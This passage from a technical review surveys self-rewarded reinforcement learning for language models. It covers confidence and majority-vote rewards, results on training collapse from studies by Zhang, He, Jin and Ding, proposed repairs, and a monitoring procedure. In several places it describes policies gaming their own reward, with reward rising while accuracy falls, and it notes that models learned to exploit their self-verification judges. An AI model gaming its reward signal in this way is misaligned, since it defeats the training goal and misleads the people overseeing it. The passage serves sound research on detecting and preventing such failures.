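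Turning scores into labels also discards the size of the difference between them. RLHF-Sharpening can use a DPO-like squared loss that sets a target for the ratio between two answers' probabilities. With β = 1, if the probabilities start at 0.5 and 0.3, the target raises their ratio from 1.7 to 2.8, and the loss rises if the ratio goes higher. SimPO uses only which answer scored higher, and its loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers widens.

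*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) similarly argues that retraining a separate reward model on all of its own labels would leave its performance unchanged, so the method keeps only the labels in which the model has high confidence. This filter helps if confident labels are more accurate, but it also keeps confident mistakes.

Methods that use known answers can also use confidence. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) uses known answers to pair correct solutions with incorrect ones, and uses confidence only to select pairs for DPO, keeping those with the largest difference in confidence.

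### Judging answers in words

A trainer can also prompt the model with a question and one of its own answers, ask it to write a score for the answer, and use the scores to form preference pairs. Huang and colleagues count this as another form of self-reward because the score comes from the model alone.

Unlike a likelihood ranking, a written judgement can favour an answer to which the policy gave a lower probability. A model may give "Saskatoon" a probability of 0.98 when asked for the capital of Saskatchewan, yet reject it when asked whether the capital is Saskatoon or Regina. Comparing the two cities can bring out knowledge that the first answer did not use. A written judgement can also take account of clarity or tone if the prompt includes them as criteria.

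Written grades have their own weaknesses. They depend on the wording of the grading prompt, and a model that firmly believes a false statement will probably approve it in an answer. In the DICE experiments, ranking pairs by the implicit reward improved the models more than ranking them by the models' written judgements. But DPO had fitted that reward directly to labelled comparisons, and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters may be poor judges.

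## When self-rewarded training collapses and how to tell in advance

In self-rewarded training, the reward can keep rising after accuracy has begun to fall. If the run continues, answers may shrink to a fraction of their original length, become repetitive or become the same for every problem. Researchers call this collapse. How soon collapse happens depends on the model, the reward and the number of training problems.

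### Early gains in format, later losses in reasoning

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five Qwen models on the 7,500 MATH problems. They compared three rewards: self-certainty, negative entropy and average log-likelihood (which this literature calls trajectory-level entropy). Each update used 128 problems with eight answers per problem, so 80 updates make about 1.4 passes over the data. The table gives accuracy (%) on MATH500 for two of the rewards.

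| Model | Reward | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Negative entropy | 52.4 | 54.0 | Collapsed | – | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Negative entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
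| Qwen3-4B | Negative entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |

The abstract describes an early gain followed by a decline below the untrained model. The self-certainty runs on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B fit this pattern, but with negative entropy both Qwen3 models were still 11 to 20 points above their starting scores at step 80. The negative-entropy run on Qwen3-4B was still not a clear success, because the model's score on AIME 2025, a much harder competition test, fell from 50.0 to 30.8 per cent, although each problem is worth almost 4 points.

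The benchmark gives credit only if the model puts its final answer in a box. For Qwen2.5-3B trained with self-certainty, Zhang and colleagues also counted correct answers in any format.

| Step | Right and boxed | Right but not boxed | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The whole gain in the first 20 steps came from boxing answers that the model already got right. By step 40 it solved 30 fewer problems than before training. (The text of the paper gives the last total as 235, which is the number of wrong answers.)

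Qwen3-1.7B shows the same progression on a problem in the paper's appendix, which is to find the remainder when a tenth-degree polynomial is divided by x² − 1. The untrained model found the right answer, −13x + 3, after about 2,800 tokens, then kept checking it until it reached the length limit. After 40 steps with the entropy reward, it gave a short, correct solution. After 80 steps, it added up the coefficients of x wrongly, answered −5x + 3 and stopped without checking. Words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe", which often precede a check, became less frequent in every model whose word counts the paper reports.

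Instruction-tuned models have less to gain because they already follow the format. To test the role of initial entropy, Zhang and colleagues mixed the weights of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version. Mixtures with up to 15 per cent instruction-tuned weights, which started with an entropy of at least 0.49, improved with self-certainty training. The 20 per cent mixture and the pure instruction-tuned model, which started with an entropy of at most 0.44, improved little or not at all. But mixing in instruction-tuned weights also changes formatting, so the experiment doesn't show whether entropy or formatting limits the gain.

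Results also depend on the set-up. The Intuitor result in the previous section, 61.2 per cent on MATH500, came from Qwen2.5-3B with the same reward, training problems and KL weight that gave 45.4 per cent here.

### Longer runs and the way each reward fails

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. When they rewarded answers that matched the majority vote, accuracy at first equalled or exceeded that of training on true answers. Later, the share of answers agreeing with the vote kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL weight and number of answers per problem for five rewards, and training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. Combining the most stable settings postponed collapse to about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the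 data.

The five rewards failed in three ways:

- Self-certainty and majority voting declined slowest and did not collapse within one pass.
- The raw probability of an answer favoured short answers, and the model's answers became too brief.
- Negative entropy and average log-likelihood led to repetition, which raises both rewards.

The last two rewards fail differently on programming problems, where they make answers much shorter. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 6,753 problems without a KL penalty. They tested four rewards: self-certainty, negative entropy, average log-likelihood and probability disparity (the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position). By step 100, just under one pass through the problems, average answer length had fallen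 from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 with all four rewards. With GRPO and real test cases, answers still averaged about 5,300 tokens.

Length normalisation evidently doesn't prevent this shrinkage. Tokens in a long chain of reasoning are probably less certain than those in the finished program, so cutting the reasoning raises the per-token average. The outputs may not stay short, either. In the appendix, which reports runs of 150 to 170 steps with the same number of samples, outputs ended near the 8,192-token limit with three of the rewards and stayed short only with self-certainty. Jin and colleagues don't explain how this fits the shrinkage at step 100.

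On LiveCodeBench v5, a test of recent programming problems, GRPO with test cases reached 15.4 per cent at step 100. Negative entropy reached 16.6 per cent at step 30 and then declined. Self-certainty fell to 9.3 per cent by step 200.

The result differed for one of the larger models. The table gives accuracy (%) on the same benchmark after training with longer answer limits for the first two models. The random column gives accuracy after training with random rewards.

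| Model | Test cases | Best confidence reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 18.5 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6 | 41.5 (self-certainty) | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 22.1 | 17.1 | 15.5 |

On Qwen3-4B, self-certainty kept its lead until the run ended at step 105. Jin and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model avoids the severe collapse. Size alone can't explain this, because the 7-billion-parameter model still collapsed severely. On a later version of the benchmark, self-certainty and GRPO scored almost the same on Qwen3-4B, at 26.3 and 26.5 per cent, so the 7-point lead may also depend on the choice of test problems. For the other two models, confidence rewards did little or no better than random ones, so random rewards are a useful control.

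Confidence also became less informative during training. Jin and colleagues compared the confidence scores of correct and incorrect programs after 105 steps. Training on self-certainty had raised both sets of scores and brought them closer together, while the GRPO model separated them better. However, Jin and colleagues pooled the programs from all problems. Easy problems tend to produce answers that are both confident and correct, so confidence can separate correct from incorrect answers across the pool even when it doesn't help to choose between answers to the same problem, which is how GRPO uses it.

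### What the convergence proof leaves unexplained

In the convergence result mentioned earlier, He and colleagues start each round of majority voting from the policy the previous round produced. If each update reached its optimum, the winning answer's odds would grow by a factor of e^(1/β) per round. With β = 1, an answer that starts with probability 0.30 would rise to 0.54, 0.76, 0.90 and 0.96 over four rounds. The remaining probability would eventually be multiplied by about e^(−1/β) each round, which is 0.37 here. Real updates stop short of the optimum, so convergence takes longer.

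A KL penalty towards the original model with weight β = 1 would stop this process at 0.54, but the runs described here use a weight of 0.005 or no penalty. At 0.005 the factor is e^200, so the penalty hardly limits where training ends up, though it can slow training down.

This proof assumes that the majority answer to each problem never changes, so it does not explain why accuracy collapses. If the majority is right on 60 per cent of the problems, accuracy on them should rise or fall to 60 per cent and stay there. In the collapsed runs, however, the majority answer became wrong on almost every problem. He et al. checked the assumption by training on one problem at a time, so that no problem could influence another.

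Another of their experiments suggests that this influence matters. They collected one set of votes on 1,024 problems and made 1,024 updates without renewing the votes. The model came to agree with the votes completely, and its accuracy on all three competition tests dropped to zero. The labels had not changed, so the damage on other problems must have come from fitting them too closely.

### Small datasets

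The number of training problems strongly affects whether training collapses. He et al. trained the same model with majority voting on subsets of DAPO-17k, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32, 128 and 512 problems were the same across three random seeds. The stable runs repeated their data most, since 600 steps cover each problem 600 times in a set of 32 but only about once in a set of 16,384.

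They also trained directly on the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 competition, without using the answers. This is test-time training, in which a model trains on the same problems it has to solve. Accuracy on those 40 problems rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved.

Another experiment used 32 training problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong, in most cases with over 40 per cent of the votes. After 100 steps no vote was right, yet accuracy still improved on both competition tests. The model can't have learned correct mathematics from these votes, so the gain probably came from a change in format or style. A small dataset therefore protects the model's general ability even when it reinforces wrong answers to the training problems.

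In a related experiment, He et al. trained a model on six problems, one at a time, whose highest-scoring answers were mostly wrong. The model's answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. But those two were favourable choices, because they were among the few problems whose answers had also become correct when the model trained on them directly.

One proposed explanation for why small training sets are safe from collapse is local overfitting, in which the model memorises a few answers without changing its general behaviour. The policy's KL divergence from the original model supports this: after 600 steps it was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

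Test-time training was less safe on code. Jin and colleagues trained on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench v5. Answers shrank later than in the main runs, at around step 70. But the model rewarded for self-certainty still fell from 16 to 10 per cent on the problems it trained on, while the one rewarded for negative entropy held at about 14. The paper gives the training length as three epochs, although 136 steps at its stated batch size would be about 31.

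### How problems pull one another towards the same answer

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a different explanation for the effect of dataset size. It starts from a simplified model with N yes-or-no problems. Each has a parameter of its own, and all of them share one more parameter that moves every answer in the same direction, as a general bias towards "yes" would. Training draws three answers per problem and rewards the majority. If p is the probability of "yes", the average update to a problem's logit is proportional to

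F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when the model leans towards "yes" and negative when it leans towards "no". It peaks at 0.096 when p is 0.79.

Suppose a model leans towards "yes" on one problem and "no" on another, each with a probability of 0.62. The two updates are equal and opposite, so the shared parameter doesn't change. Now suppose that chance shifts both logits by 0.2 towards "yes". The model becomes more confident on the first problem, whose update grows to 0.075, and less confident on the second, whose update shrinks to −0.036. The net update to the shared parameter is now about 0.04 towards "yes", which adds to the original shift.

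If both problems start at 0.88 instead, the same nudge gives updates of 0.072 and −0.087. The net push is −0.015, so the nudge fades. This happens because the model has little left to learn on a problem it is already very confident about, so becoming more confident weakens that problem's update. The boundary is at 0.79, and above it the nudge fades, so confident models avoid collapse in this theory.

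Undecided problems do not stay undecided, because each one sharpens towards its own preferred answer. The outcome is therefore a race. With twice as many problems, training visits each one half as often, and they remain undecided for twice as long. The shared parameter, however, collects updates from every batch and moves as fast as before. Above a critical number of problems, the shared push grows large enough to reverse the minority before it has settled:

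critical N ≈ 2.64 / ( λ² · log[ 0.096 / F ] )

Here λ measures how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer, and F is the update at the start of training. The table compares the formula with simulations at λ = 0.1.

| Initial probability of the preferred answer | Formula | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 160 | 189 |
| 0.62 | 510 | 536 |
| 0.75 | 10,300 | 8,740 |
| Above 0.79 | No collapse | No collapse |

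Ding fitted the constant 2.64 to simulations that include those in the table, so the table tests the formula's shape but not its overall level. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to between a quarter and a fifth of its previous value. Batch size matters much less, since a sixteenfold increase only about doubled the critical number.

Training on one problem can also help prevent collapse on others. If becoming more confident on one problem makes the model more confident in its existing answers to the others, its answers to all of them settle sooner. When this effect is strong enough, adding problems no longer causes collapse in the model.

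Ding then trained a small Transformer to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. A version designed to rule out any shared bias never collapsed into a single answer. Adding the bias back restored the collapse, and a strong bias caused it in almost every run. In the ordinary version, collapse became more common with more training problems and with less confident starting models. This is good evidence for the mechanism in this kind of network. But Ding did not test pretrained language models, and nobody has measured λ in one, so the theory can't yet explain numerically the gap between 128 and 512 problems.

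The predictions for the Transformer were poorly calibrated. Ding measured the couplings between problems before training and used them to simulate each run. The simulation gave a case that collapsed a higher risk than one that didn't about 87 per cent of the time. But its yes-or-no predictions were right in only 71 per cent of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, and the formula alone was right in 58 per cent. Most errors underestimated the risk of collapse. One network started with almost no problems in the unstable range, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. This is partly because the couplings change as the network learns. High initial confidence is therefore a favourable sign in a real network, but it doesn't guarantee stability.

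### The collapse step as a test of a model

He and colleagues propose choosing a base model for training on true answers by how long it can train on its own rewards before it collapses. They train each candidate with majority voting and record the step at which reward accuracy, the share of answers for which the vote and the true solution give the same reward, falls below 1 per cent.

Seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 under settings chosen to speed up collapse. Models that collapsed later tended to gain more on AIME 2024 when trained for one epoch on true answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the gap between a model's accuracy in one attempt and its success within 256 attempts. The collapse test used 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, while the full training runs used 6.66 billion.

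The evidence is weaker than the strong correlation suggests. Three of the models collapse almost at once and the other four last at least five times as long, so the measure mainly separates two groups. Seven models are too few to show that it can rank similar candidates. Computing reward accuracy also requires true answers, although He and colleagues say that the test needs none. Finally, a threshold of 1 per cent marks the end of a collapse, which is far too late for deciding when to stop a useful run.

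The step at which a model collapses also depends on the task and the reward. The R1-Distill model that Jin and colleagues trained on code with confidence rewards collapsed within one epoch. In a separate comparison on DAPO-17k, the same model kept its reward accuracy above 80 per cent throughout majority-vote training, whereas the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to near zero by step 200 and that of Llama-3.1-8B by step 40. The two base models also started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions, so high entropy seems to give a model more room for early gains and less resistance to collapse.

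### Repairs and the outside information they use

A KL penalty needs no outside information beyond the original model, and it slows collapse but does not prevent it. For self-certainty on code, Jin and colleagues report 13.0 per cent with a penalty weight of 0.005 and 9.3 per cent without the penalty. The first figure is from step 80 and the second from step 200, so the real benefit is probably smaller. Fewer samples per problem also appeared to help, but those runs were shorter. They recommend high sampling temperatures, yet for all four rewards a temperature of 1.2 ended with lower accuracy than 0.8, even when it peaked higher early on.

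Two of the repairs in Ding depend on knowledge of the task. One adds a bonus for keeping "yes" and "no" equally common across the batch, which suits only tasks whose true answers are balanced. In the Transformer, the bonus prevented collapse into a single answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned another rule that was balanced but unrelated to the task. The other repair, the design without a shared bias, requires that swapping the two halves of the input reverse the correct answer, and few real tasks have this symmetry.

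Switching to true rewards is more promising, provided the switch comes early. Jin and colleagues took checkpoints from confidence training and trained them for 40 more steps with GRPO, using test cases for the reward. GRPO from scratch reached 15.4 per cent.

| Reward in the first stage | Best accuracy after switching at step 50 | After switching at step 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1 | 12.0 |
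| Negative entropy | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| Probability disparity | 14.6 | 14.2 |
| Average log-likelihood | 14.3 | 13.9, falling to 12.9 |

Switching to GRPO late left lasting damage in the model first trained with self-certainty, while the models first trained with negative entropy and probability disparity nearly recovered. Training with a self-rewarded first stage never did better than GRPO alone. A first stage might still reduce the number of steps that need test cases, which are often the expensive part of training on code.

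He and colleagues also used the model's written judgements of its own solutions as the reward, which they call self-verification. The Countdown task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and such an expression is hard to find but easy to check. Self-verification clearly beat average log-likelihood for models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The judgements became less accurate around step 200, as the policy learned to exploit them, and then recovered.

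An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B rose from just over 60 to over 80 per cent with either of two verification prompts, but the base model learned with only one. He and colleagues classify self-verification as an external reward, although the verdict comes from the model itself. The outside information is the choice of a task that is easy to check. The policy couldn't influence a verdict from a compiler, a proof checker or, on Countdown, a calculator.

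### A procedure for a label-free run

In these studies, every reliable way of detecting collapse uses some true answers, so a trainer needs labelled problems even when the reward is computed without them. A few hundred are enough for monitoring, since the standard error is about 3 percentage points with 300 problems and an accuracy near 50 per cent.

1. **Set aside two labelled sets.** Both should resemble the intended use and stay out of training. One is for monitoring and the other for a single check at the end, because choosing the best of many checkpoints exaggerates its score. Add a small labelled set from another task to detect losses like the one on AIME 2025.

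2. **Measure the majority before training.** Sample about 16 answers per problem and compute both the average accuracy and the accuracy of the majority answer. If these are 45 and 58 per cent, sharpening has up to 13 points to gain on problems of this kind as long as the votes stay the same. If they are equal, it has nothing to offer. With a confidence reward, also check how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong answer to the same problem. Chance is 50 per cent.

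3. **Separate format from ability.** Count answers that are right but fail on format. If there are many, a better prompt or a little supervised training may deliver the same gain with less risk.

4. **Run a short pilot.** In the runs above that improved and then declined, accuracy often peaked between steps 20 and 50. A pilot of 50 steps, with a checkpoint and an evaluation every 10, covers that range. Run the same pilot with random rewards. If the two do equally well, the confidence signal contributes nothing. When comparing base models, use the same data and settings for each and compare how long their votes stay accurate.

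5. **Fix the stopping rules in advance.** The thresholds below are starting points that no study has tested.

| What to monitor | Stop if |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the labelled set | It is 3 points below its best at two successive evaluations |
| Reward and labelled accuracy together | The reward has risen for 30 steps and accuracy has not |
| Average answer length | It falls below half its starting value, or many more answers reach the limit |
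| Most common final answer across different problems | Its share doubles |
| Accuracy on the second task | It falls by more than the loss accepted in advance |

6. **Return to the best checkpoint.** The last one is often worse. If true rewards are available for a second stage, start it from a checkpoint that precedes any marked fall in answer length or entropy.
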